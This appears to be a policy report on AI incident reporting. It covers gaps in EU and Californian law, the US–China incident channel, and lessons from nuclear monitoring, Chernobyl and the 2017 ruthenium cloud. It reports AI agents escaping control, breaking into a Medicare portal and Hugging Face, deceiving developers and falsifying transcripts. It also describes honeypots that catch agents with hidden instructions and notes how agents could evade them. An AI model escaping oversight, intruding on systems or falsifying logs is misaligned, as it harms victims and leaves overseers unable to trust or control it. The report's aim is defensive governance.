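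The ricin case shows a problem with asking first whether AI was involved. If a suspect had asked a chatbot for help, the proof would be in the developer's logs, which the police might not know to request. The hospital in the first section could not have confirmed AI involvement on the night of the intrusion either. Recording a level of confidence in the answer helps only if weak early evidence is enough to keep a case open.

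The criteria rightly leave out the culprit's intentions, because responders rarely know these at the start. The World Health Organization's rules likewise require states to report certain outbreaks, whether natural or deliberate. Under the third question, both the Hugging Face and Medicare intrusions would probably have gone straight to the international level as losses of control, without anyone having to establish why the agents acted.

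Gomez and colleagues also identify four design patterns that cause laws to miss incidents. One is requiring a report only after harm is confirmed, because a developer may never see the harm. Another is judging each incident separately. The EU's financial rules require banks to combine incidents that have the same cause, but neither the AI Act nor SB 53 has an equivalent requirement.

Some thresholds are also nearly impossible for engineers to test. To detect a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, a developer first has to list all the relevant obligations and work out what a breach of each would look like in its data. The financial rules instead use measurable thresholds, such as more than 100,000 affected clients or more than 24 hours of disruption.

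The fourth pattern is treating a continuous harm as a single event. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. This kind of harm has no single event that would start a 15-day reporting deadline. Gomez and colleagues suggest that regulators establish a normal rate and require a report when the rate rises abnormally, much as banks monitor losses from fraud. This would need shared definitions and steady data from several developers, and neither exists yet.

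The stress test supports these findings less firmly than its name suggests. Gomez and colleagues wrote the criteria, chose the cases and judged the results, and they accept that other assessors might have decided differently. They applied their own criteria to the ten cases, not those of the AI Act or SB 53, so their conclusions about those laws rest mainly on reading the texts. Two of the five cases they escalated, the deepfakes and the psychological harm, are also hard to reconcile with their own scale. Neither reached the required fourth level in any single category of harm, and both qualified only because the assessors considered the combined effect.

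They also cite the wrong part of SB 53. They take the definition of a critical safety incident from section 1107 of California's Labor Code, which protects whistleblowers and covers thefts of model weights that cause only property damage. The duty to report is in the Business and Professions Code, which covers such thefts only if they lead to death or bodily injury, so the duty is narrower on stolen weights than they state. It is broader in another respect. They present the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion as governing reporting in general, but those figures define only catastrophic risk, and a developer must report a loss of control that injures one person. Their main criticism still holds, since deception of the developer is the only trigger that does not require confirmed harm.

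### Other countries and the OECD's common form

Most governments have even less to rely on. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer. Only 22% of the provisions it found were in binding law. Duties to report incidents mostly used channels set up for other purposes, and they fell on the businesses that use or supply AI applications, not on the companies that train the models. In such a country, the hospital might have to report the intrusion to a health or cybersecurity regulator, while the foreign developer whose agent caused it would have no duty to report to that regulator.

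A second survey had similar results. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries for the World Internet Conference and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. They used public information, so they could have missed confidential arrangements between agencies.

Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close many of these gaps without waiting for an international agreement. They also discuss Anton Leicht's sceptical view that states without a frontier developer have little power over the companies that build frontier AI and should concentrate on how businesses use it. The two positions are compatible for incident reporting. A government can require its own hospitals and banks to report the incidents they see, which would at least reveal that something has happened, but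 it would still need the developer's records to find out why.

Governments could compare such reports more easily if every report used the same form. Sidhu and colleagues note that the OECD intends its 29-item reporting form to be a global benchmark. The European Commission wants its guidance on Article 73 to align with the OECD form, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. But the draft guidance doesn't cover the Article 55 duty on general-purpose models.

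The OECD has a shared form for reporting incidents, but it cannot make a company submit a report, set it a deadline or fine it for not reporting. The form's mandatory items are only those a report needs to be complete. National law also determines how much information there is to share. If California copied one of its reports into the OECD's form, most of the 29 items would be blank unless the developer had volunteered more than the four items the state must request.

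### Mandatory reporting and candour

Mandatory reporting could make companies less candid. If prosecutors or claimants can use a report against the company that wrote it, its lawyers have reason to disclose as little as the law allows, and its managers have reason not to search for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it chose to search its old training runs. The American deadlines start only when a company discovers an incident or determines that one occurred, so a company that never searches may never have to report.

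Voluntary disclosure has not worked well either. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI and other AI firms often revealed their agents' escapes weeks or months later, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. Gomez and colleagues argue that reporting should be compulsory because developers have little incentive to report. Their argument is good, provided that the law also makes it safer for developers to report honestly.

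Legislators have begun to add protections for those who report. The Commission has made clear that a report under Article 55 is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. California keeps reports confidential and forbids frontier developers from punishing employees responsible for managing safety risks if they disclose serious dangers to the authorities. Australia's review recommended exploring legal protection for developers that report incidents. These measures do not grant immunity. A claimant might still use the facts in a European report, and SB 53 does not stop California's attorney general from relying on a developer's report when seeking a penalty.

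A better arrangement would protect the report but not the underlying evidence. A company could then send early and incomplete findings without giving claimants an admission to use against it, and the family of the patient who died could still ask a court for the agent's session log. Penalties for failing to report would also have to be higher. California's SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the $500 million annual revenue threshold for a large developer, and sets no penalty for smaller frontier developers. Reports of near misses need the strongest protection, because no one has been injured who could complain and the developer may be the only one who knows.

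## The US–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other directly about AI incidents. No European or American reporting law requires such warnings. By late November, neither government had said the channel was working, published a definition of an incident, or named the officials who would answer.

### From the first proposal to the Shenzhen meeting

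The United States and China agreed to hold a formal dialogue on AI when President Trump visited Beijing in May (South China Morning Post, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a channel for AI incidents on 20 September, when he met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, for trade talks in Manhattan. Bessent wanted each government to notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events (Stanciuc, 2026). He presented this as a way to communicate, not a treaty. The United States kept its export controls on AI chips out of the talks, although China had long wanted to reopen that issue. China did not respond publicly to the proposal at first.

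The United States and China reached an agreement within the week, at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House announced on 25 September that they had agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's statement the next day was almost identical but used "AI" instead of "SI".

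SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use it. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". The White House plainly means AI in general, but someone could later argue that a channel for super intelligence covers only the most advanced systems.

The texts also differ on the timing of the next round of the dialogue, which is "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. He and Bessent had already held the first round during the September trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

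Neither text includes Bessent's original threshold of a national security event. Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not explain what would count as an incident. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent spoke of a direct channel for "serious" incidents and said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes his hope that the dialogue would "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) points out that Bessent did not say whether the channel was operating.

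According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Bessent wanted each side to be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. That would work for an escaped American agent, but less well for deliberate attacks. The GTG-1002 group used Claude, so the United States would have had to warn China about a spying campaign that Anthropic blamed on China. China might not know about an ARTEX attack that ran on a private copy of a Chinese model.

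Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI security risks and for keeping AI under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry's account described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore" a notification mechanism. That wording is weaker than September's promise to establish a channel, but it is the newspaper's, and neither government has said it is backing away from that promise.

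After returning home, Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the two presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding could discourage warnings about military accidents, because a government that reported an attack by its own AI would be admitting that it had broken its word.

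In late November the position was as follows:

| Subject | In both governments' statements | Announced only by Bessent | Undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI | Exchange views on risks and benefits, with another round in November | Exchange methods for testing advanced models | Schedule after November |
| Incident channel | The two countries will establish one | Prompt warnings about serious incidents involving a side's own models | What counts as an incident, the deadline, who answers and what follows a warning |
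| Military AI | Nothing in writing | Humans take part in all major military decisions | Which decisions are major and how to check compliance |

The American government may not want to specify much more about the channel. Before the September summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned afterwards that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". That view is compatible with a channel that only carries messages, but not with one that gives Chinese officials a right to question American companies.

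### What earlier hotlines achieved

Washington and Moscow set up the best-known hotline in 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis a year earlier, American officials had needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters. The hotline used teleprinters, because written messages were less likely to cause misunderstandings than a telephone conversation through interpreters.

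The Washington–Moscow hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate. Soviet warships were following the American fleet, so Moscow could compare his message with what the aircraft did.

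In December 1979 President Jimmy Carter used the link to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops, which Carter publicly called false. The equipment worked on both occasions, but in 1979 the reply only worsened the dispute.

In June 2013 Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed on similar arrangements for cyber incidents. The two countries' emergency response teams would exchange technical data about malicious software, and their nuclear risk reduction centres, already staffed around the clock, would pass on urgent questions about cyber incidents. A telephone line would connect the White House's cybersecurity coordinator with a senior official at Russia's Security Council. Unlike Obama and Putin, Trump and Xi have not settled who would answer on each side.

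On 31 October 2016, the United States used the link between the nuclear centres to warn Russia against interfering in the presidential election. Russia confirmed receipt the next day but replied only after the election, when it denied the accusation. The arrangements got the warning to the right people but did not oblige them to investigate it.

American officials have sometimes been unable to get any answer from China. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near the island of Hainan, and for about twelve hours the American ambassador could not reach senior Chinese officials. The two defence ministries opened a telephone link in 2008. But in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart.

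Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, attributes these silences to how the Chinese government works. In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), she says no Chinese official wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have chosen a response, "which may take days if not longer". An intrusion with a tool like ARTEX could be over by then. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the two governments also promised at the September summit to speed up their work on military crisis communications. Faster equipment will not help, however, if the person who answers has no authority to speak.

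### What experts want from the channel

Shortly before the September summit, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published proposals for preventing an AI accident from starting a war. Both had taken part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. As AsiaOne reports, Jiang worries that one country's defensive AI could respond automatically to suspicious activity and the other country could mistake the response for an attack. He proposes a dedicated military hotline, so that a government could explain that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

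Jiang would also ban AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems, and would add protections for energy, finance and health care. He wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two countries don't use the phrase for very different degrees of autonomy. Sisson would allow only humans to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Neither government has publicly endorsed these proposals.

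Economic officials run the governments' dialogue. This may help, since trade talks have given Bessent and He reason to meet regularly. But in China the foreign ministry's arms control department handles AI as a security issue, while in Washington several agencies share that work. If a Chinese power station failed, Treasury staff would have to ask the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and perhaps a dozen companies whether an American AI system was responsible.

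Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 15 November, was more concerned with accidents like OpenAI's. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes him as calling a hotline potentially "a step in the right direction". He argued that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it would be unclear how one government could assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. In the same article, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would staff each end of the hotline.

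*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly. Routine contact might reduce the delays that Freeman describes. If officials exchanged test messages and reports of minor incidents every month, the Chinese side might give its duty officers standing permission to reply. The institute's CATALINK project aims to build a resilient global communications system for preventing conflict.

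Even a well-staffed channel would depend on governments having information to share. Lee and Hedlin argue in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that AI companies in both countries do not currently give their governments this information. The United States has no federal duty to report AI safety incidents, and the voluntary accord that leading companies signed at the White House in September commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but not to reporting them to regulators. The federal centre that tests AI models has a budget of about $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart.

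China's government has broad authority over technology companies, and its internet regulator has recently required safety tests, traceable models and protection against loss of control. But several ministries and agencies share supervision, and some lack technical staff. Lee and Hedlin point out that many of the best experts work at research institutes that cannot demand a company's internal records. They want China to divide the work more clearly, with the internet regulator setting the reporting rules and technical bodies checking the tests. For the United States, they recommend mandatory testing and outside auditors chosen and paid by an industry body or government agency.

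The argument is convincing for accidents inside a company. If the Medicare portal had been Chinese, the American government would have had nothing to report to China until OpenAI chose to disclose the incident. The argument is weaker when the victim notices first. China could then use the channel to send the American government an address and a time, and ask it to find the company responsible.

### How much a message should change the receiver's mind

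Suppose an AI agent in the United States has broken into a Chinese power company's network, and Washington tells Beijing that it was an accident. As evidence, Washington offers the agent's log, which contains no human order to attack. The example below uses invented numbers to show what determines how much Beijing should believe this claim.

Suppose Beijing initially thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely, so it expects 100 of each in 200 such cases. Washington offers a log like this in 90 of the accidents. If it could also produce a convincing fake in 30 of the attacks, Beijing would receive 120 logs, 90 of them from accidents. Receiving a log would therefore raise Beijing's estimate of the chance of an accident from 50% to 75%. A one in four chance of a deliberate attack on the electricity supply would still worry any government. But if outside checking cut the number of convincing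 fakes from 30 to 3, 90 of the 93 logs would come from accidents, and the estimate would rise to about 97%.

The same calculation works for any starting belief. The log multiplies the odds of an accident by the rate at which it appears in accidents divided by the rate at which it appears in attacks. That ratio is 3 without checking (90 divided by 30) and 30 with it (90 divided by 3). If Beijing initially thought an attack four times as likely as an accident, an unchecked log would raise its estimate of the chance of an accident from 20% to only 43%, while a checked one would raise it to 88%. Checking therefore matters most when relations are bad and Beijing is inclined to suspect an attack.

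The calculation also shows why Lee and Hedlin's concern is serious. If the American government could get the log from the company in only 30% of accidents, Beijing would receive a log as often after attacks as after accidents, so receiving one would not help it tell them apart. Failing to send a log would also look suspicious. In the original example, without checking, 10 accidents and 70 attacks come with no log, so if the American government had no log to send, Beijing would put the chance of an accident at only 12.5%.

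A victim can check some of an AI company's claims without outsiders, as Services Australia did when it compared OpenAI's claims with its own server logs. But the victim cannot tell from its logs whether a person ordered the intrusion. The company's transcripts might reveal this, though agents can falsify them even when the company is honest, as they did in the Hugging Face case.

### The case for a channel without verification

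A channel would be quick and cheap to set up if neither government had the right to verify the other's reports. The Washington–Moscow hotline opened ten weeks after the US and Soviet governments signed the agreement. An AI channel would need secure equipment, translators and duty officers with technical training, but it would not need inspectors, and companies would not have to show their models to a foreign government. Warnings would also arrive faster without verification. If an AI agent were moving through a hospital's network, a warning that took a week to verify would come too late to help.

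The receiver can also act on some messages without trusting the sender. If Washington sends the addresses of the machines an AI agent is using, Beijing can block them and see whether the intrusion stops. Shutting the machines down is better evidence of good faith than a statement of regret, because Washington gives up any attack it was conducting from them, though a spy who had already copied the files would lose little.

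An attacker could use the channel to gain time. A government could order an intrusion, report that one of its AI agents had escaped, and promise an investigation while the agent spread through the victim's network. After one such deception, the victim would probably discount honest warnings too. Without a way to verify such reports, both governments would then trust the channel least in a grave crisis, when they most needed it.

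The risk that an attacker will lie is a good reason to limit what a message can achieve, but not to abandon the channel. A victim should contain an intrusion at once, whatever the other government tells it, and use the message only in deciding whether to delay retaliation. An attacker would then gain less by lying. The two governments could also agree now on what a warning must contain, as states did for nuclear accidents after Chernobyl. For an AI incident, the warning might include the time, the machines and model involved, the steps taken to stop the agent, and a promise to preserve the logs for anyone later authorized to examine them.

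## Chernobyl and the monitoring of nuclear events

A reactor at the Chernobyl power plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded in the early hours of 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union did not warn other countries, and the rest of the world learned of the accident more than two days later because of radiation detectors in Sweden. Governments agreed on what a nuclear warning must contain only after this failure.

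### How Swedish instruments revealed the accident

On the morning of Monday 28 April, workers who had picked up radioactive material outdoors set off radiation alarms at the gate of Forsmark, a nuclear power plant on Sweden's east coast. The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) reports that they were leaving the plant, but Snihs's *Consequences in Sweden of the Chernobyl accident* (1986) reports that they were arriving. Managers feared that the plant was leaking and sent about 800 people to an assembly point ten kilometres away, according to Kyiv Post's *The discovery*.

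Swedish scientists ruled that out in about three hours. A research centre 200 kilometres down the coast also reported abnormal radiation, and so did Finland and Denmark. At 12:15 the news reached Sweden's defence research institute, which ran a network of air samplers built to check whether states were obeying nuclear test bans. Its analysts examined the latest filter from Stockholm and found proportions of radioactive substances that pointed to a reactor accident rather than a bomb. An automatic weather calculation made that morning traced Stockholm's air back over the Baltic republics, Belarus and Ukraine. By about 13:00 the analysts had excluded every Swedish reactor and listed five Soviet nuclear sites as possible sources, including Chernobyl.

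They could not yet tell which of the five it was. Jensen and Lindhe recall in *Monitoring the fallout* that people first suspected the Ignalina plant in Lithuania, which is much closer to Sweden than Chernobyl is. Air force jets collected samples that afternoon, partly to rule out the small chance that a nuclear-powered satellite had fallen. The Soviet Union confirmed the accident the same evening, according to *Airborne gamma radiation measurements after the Chernobyl accident*, by Sweden's geological survey (SGU).

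Some of Sweden's 25 permanent radiation stations began recording higher levels on 27 April, a day before the alarm at Forsmark. Records are little use as a warning until someone acts on them. For example, OpenAI took almost eight weeks to notice the Australian Medicare breach in its own records.

Early warning mattered because people could still reduce the harm. Outdoor radiation near the town of Gävle rose to about 100 times its normal level. Swedish authorities had farmers keep dairy cows indoors wherever the grass was too contaminated, and radioactive iodine in dairy milk stayed well below the safety limit.

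### The duty to warn

Five months after the explosion, on 26 September, states adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), a treaty of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear energy in Vienna. The treaty needed the consent of only three states to take effect, and it did so a month later.

The text, as printed in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), requires a warning when an accident meets three conditions:

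- it involves one of the listed nuclear facilities or activities
- it releases radioactive material or is likely to do so
- the release has crossed or may cross a border, and could be significant for another state's radiological safety

The state must report an accident even if nobody is at fault, including accidents at private companies under its jurisdiction. A similar treaty for AI would have required the American government to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. To comply, the government would have needed a law requiring OpenAI to report the breach to it first.

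The state must report in two stages. It must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the states that may be affected what kind of accident happened, when and, where appropriate, exactly where. It must then promptly send further details, including the facility involved, the cause, the amount and composition of the release, the weather, monitoring results and the protective measures it has taken. It has to report only what it knows at the time, and may give an "assumed" cause. A government therefore cannot justify silence, as OpenAI did, by saying that it is still investigating.

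The IAEA passes warnings on to other states. Each member must name a contact point that is available around the clock. The United States and China have not yet done this for their AI channel.

The list of facilities and activities omits nuclear weapons. It includes "any nuclear reactor wherever located", so under that wording a leaking submarine reactor would count, but a warhead that burned in a plane crash would not. States may report nuclear weapons accidents voluntarily. The major powers would probably insist on a similar exception for military AI, which could exclude the accidents most likely to cause a war.

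The Convention sets no penalty for failing to report an accident, and it does not give the IAEA power to inspect the site of a suspected one. States that disagree about their obligations must negotiate. After a year, either side can take the dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a state can opt out of both when it joins. The state that has the accident also judges first whether the release could matter to other states.

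A duty to notify has some value even without penalties. A government that wants to be open knows whom to call and what to tell them, and one that stays silent can no longer claim that it owed nobody a warning. But the duty relies on the government with the most to hide, so other states still need their own monitoring instruments.

### A monitoring system for a treaty not in force

The largest set of shared instruments belongs to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions and opened for signature in 1996. Its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, coordinates a worldwide network of stations and laboratories. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives its progress:

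| Type of facility | What it detects | Planned | Certified by end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic stations | Shock waves in the ground | 170 | 155 |
| Hydroacoustic stations | Sound waves in the ocean | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound stations | Sound in the air too low for people to hear | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide stations | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, gases | 80 | 73 |
| Laboratories | Radioactive material in samples from the stations | 16 | 14 |
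| Total | | 337 | 307 |

The technologies complement one another. Seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound stations can locate an explosion within hours or less, but they may not be able to tell a small nuclear test from a large conventional explosion. Radionuclide stations can show that an explosion was nuclear if some material escapes and the wind carries it to a station.

The countries that host the stations own and operate them. Data travel over a secure network to the International Data Centre in Vienna, where software and human analysts combine the signals into lists of events. The centre flags events that appear to be earthquakes or to have other non-nuclear causes, so that governments can concentrate on the rest. The treaty (CTBTO edition, 2023) gives every member equal access to all the data, raw and processed, whether or not it can afford its own stations.

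The treaty leaves "final judgements with regard to the nature of any event" to states, so the centre does not decide whether an event was a nuclear test. If a government asks the centre's experts to help identify a source, their analysis counts as that government's own product, though every other member can see it. This makes it easier for rival states to host stations and trust the data, because the secretariat never accuses any of them, but it also means that disputes over the same data can continue indefinitely.

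The treaty is not in force because nine of the 44 named states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. The governments that signed it already fund and run the monitoring system through a preparatory commission, but they cannot yet use the treaty's power to inspect a suspected test site. Once the treaty is in force, inspectors could search up to 1,000 square kilometres for 60 days, with a possible extension of 70 days. Nobody from the accusing or the accused state could be on the inspection team.

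An American accusation in February 2026 showed the effect of this gap. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that the United States accused China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020, and that China denied it. In its first statement, on 6 February, the CTBTO (2026) said that its system had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at the time of the alleged explosion. A small test could still have gone undetected, because the system can reliably identify only explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb.

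On 17 February the organisation said in a second statement (2026) that its network had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, far below that threshold. The data alone could not establish their cause with confidence. The same day an American official, Christopher Yeaw, put the alleged test's magnitude at about 2.75, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. The organisation had no right to inspect the site, so it could neither confirm the accusation nor clear China.

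### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

North Korea has announced its nuclear tests, and the monitoring system detected all six. The source of a radioactive cloud that drifted over Europe in the autumn of 2017 was harder to establish because no government admitted to causing it. Monitoring stations in many countries detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that forms in reactor fuel. *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium* (Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues, 2019) compiled about 1,100 measurements of the air and 200 of material that had settled on surfaces. The highest readings exceeded 150 millibecquerels per cubic metre of air, or about one radioactive decay every seven seconds. These levels were harmless to people but indicated a large release somewhere.

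A reactor accident would have released many radioactive substances, as Chernobyl did, but these stations found almost only ruthenium. That suggested the source was a plant that reprocesses used reactor fuel by dissolving it and separating its ingredients. Scientists used weather models to trace the cloud to the southern Urals in Russia, the site of Mayak, one of the world's largest nuclear complexes. Masson and colleagues ruled out a crashed satellite as the source, and they also ruled out Romania, despite high readings there.

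The cloud also carried traces of ruthenium-103, which allowed scientists to estimate how long the fuel had been out of the reactor. Half of any quantity of ruthenium-103 decays in about 39 days, while ruthenium-106 takes about 372 days. The ratio of the first to the second therefore halves roughly every 44 days once the fuel leaves the reactor, and scientists who know the starting ratio can calculate the fuel's age from the ratio they measure. They estimated that the fuel was unusually young, only a year and a half to two years out of the reactor.

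The starting ratio depends on how long the fuel was in use, which nobody outside the plant knew. Fuel for making weapons plutonium spends much less time in a reactor than fuel for generating electricity. *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* (Hopp, Zok and colleagues, 2020) investigated which kind it was by examining forms of ruthenium that do not decay on five air filters from Vienna. Four filters from before and after the episode contained these forms in their natural proportions. The proportions on the fifth, in use from 28 September to 4 October, matched a mixture of natural ruthenium and ruthenium from fuel at the end of its life in a Russian-designed civilian power reactor.

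Hopp and colleagues concluded that the release most likely came from reprocessing such fuel at Mayak after too short a cooling period. They discuss an Italian laboratory's order as a possible reason for the short cooling. The laboratory wanted a compact, highly radioactive source for a physics experiment, and making one from ordinary power-station fuel would have required fuel that had cooled for two years or less, instead of the usual three.

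Rosatom, the Russian state corporation that owns Mayak, denied that any of its sites had had an incident in September or October. The IAEA asked 43 countries in the region whether they knew of an event that could explain the cloud, and none reported one. A Russian nuclear safety institute set up an international commission, which met twice in 2018 and agreed that the release amounted to about 100 trillion becquerels. Other scientists had estimated 250 trillion. The commission heard from a Russian official who had inspected Mayak in November 2017 and seen no anomalies. The institute's deputy director also argued that a release at Mayak would have left extreme contamination in the soil around the plant. Testing the soil is a reasonable check, but outsiders would have needed access to the area to do it.

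By 2020 no country had accepted responsibility, and no state is known to have brought a legal claim. Even if Russia had admitted the release, it could have argued that the Convention required no warning, because levels harmless to people abroad were not significant for other states' safety. A claim for breach of due diligence would have faced a similar problem, because that duty concerns serious harm. Scientists had a strong case for where the release came from, but the evidence of what went wrong would be in the plant's records and its workers' memories, and Russia controlled access to both.

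### Possible sensors for AI incidents

There is no network comparable to the CTBTO's for detecting AI incidents. Governments could instead draw on logs from AI and cloud companies, data from network defenders, decoy servers, and records of large computing clusters.

Company logs are the most informative source, because they can show an agent's instructions as well as its actions. They are less reliable as an alarm. Anthropic's monitoring caught the GTG-1002 campaign while it was under way, but OpenAI's staff let the company's hacking tests continue after two alerts. Company logs also don't cover open-weight models that attackers run on their own machines.

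Network defenders include security firms, government response teams and the victims themselves. They see attacks regardless of which model was used, and they can compare many victims. But their data are noisy, as the conflicting counts of ARTEX's victims showed. A shared system would need agreed definitions of an attempt and a breach for its totals to mean much.

Decoy servers are the closest equivalent to Sweden's air samplers, because a government can set them up at home without asking any company for access. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, first published in 2024) describes decoys that Palisade Research, an American group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, built to identify AI agents. The decoys look like poorly protected servers, and the text they send back to an intruder contains hidden instructions. An ordinary hacking program doesn't respond to these instructions, but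 a language model may follow them. A person might follow them too, so the researchers also measured response time, since a sensible answer within a second or two probably came from a model.

In about three months, the decoys recorded roughly 8.1 million hacking attempts. The researchers identified eight as potential AI agents and had confirmed two by April 2025, according to MIT Technology Review. The other six may have been false positives. Nobody knows how many agents the decoys missed, since a well-designed agent would ignore the hidden instructions or wait before answering.

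Because so few of the attempts came from agents, even a very accurate test could produce mostly false alarms. A test that wrongly flagged one ordinary attempt in 100,000 would produce about 81 false alarms in 8.1 million attempts, ten times the number of candidates that Palisade found. Requiring both obedience and speed reduces false alarms but misses more agents. This trade-off has probably changed since then, because agents like those that Amazon's decoys recorded are now much more common.

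A decoy also detects only intruders that visit it. It works well against an attacker who scans the whole internet for weak machines, but the agent that broke into the Medicare portal was looking for a particular statistic and had no reason to visit a decoy.

Records of large computing clusters can show who rented chips, when, and how many. Combined with data on electricity use, they could help a government notice a large undeclared training run or narrow down who was operating thousands of agents at once. They are less useful for detecting intrusions, because an attacker can run ARTEX on a cheap model with little computing power, and a cluster running an attack may look the same as one doing legitimate work. Nobody appears to have detected an AI incident this way yet.

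### How far the comparison with fallout holds

Radioactive fallout crosses borders, so Sweden could collect it on an air filter over Stockholm without Soviet permission and identify a reactor accident from that filter alone. When an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network, the equivalent evidence is the hospital's logs. The hospital can share these with other governments, but they contain much less information about the source than the filter did.

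Fallout is also very hard to fake. To incriminate Mayak, someone would have had to put the right mixture of ruthenium isotopes onto filters across Europe, in quantities consistent with the wind. Anyone with enough access can edit a digital log, and matching copies don't show that it is authentic, because copies of an altered log match too. Investigators therefore need independent observations, as when OpenAI and Hugging Face separately found the same outside account. Digital evidence is easier to preserve, however, because it can be copied. A victim can give identical logs to ten governments in minutes, whereas scientists use up part of a filter when they analyse it.

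Physical samples can last for years. Hopp and colleagues could examine filters from 2015 because someone in Vienna had kept them. A company can delete its logs in seconds, deliberately or under a routine schedule, and an AI agent with administrator access may be able to do the same.

A company could partly make up for this by computing a short digital fingerprint of each log as its systems create it, and depositing the fingerprint with an outside body. Any later change to the log would produce a different fingerprint, so investigators could detect the change without having read the log in advance. The fingerprint reveals almost nothing about customers. But it cannot prove that the original log was accurate or complete, or restore a log that the company has deleted.

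The comparison with nuclear monitoring is closer for identifying an incident's cause than for detecting the incident. Europe's filters could not show why the ruthenium escaped, and Hugging Face's logs could not show why the agents attacked. Governments could build a useful early-warning network from decoys and victims' logs. Like the test-ban system, it could give every member the same data and leave accusations to states. It might warn a hospital that agents were attacking other hospitals, but it could not establish whether anyone had ordered the attacks.

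## Air accidents and the downing of flight MH17

Air filters helped scientists trace the ruthenium cloud of 2017 to a region of Russia, but foreign investigators had no right to go there to find out what had gone wrong. Aviation has rules that determine which country investigates a crash, which others may take part and what evidence they may see. The rules also keep the inquiry separate from any finding of blame. In 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, and investigators had to apply these rules to an attack. They published the cause within 15 months, but the legal dispute over who was responsible is still going on 12 years after the attack.

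### Who investigates a crash

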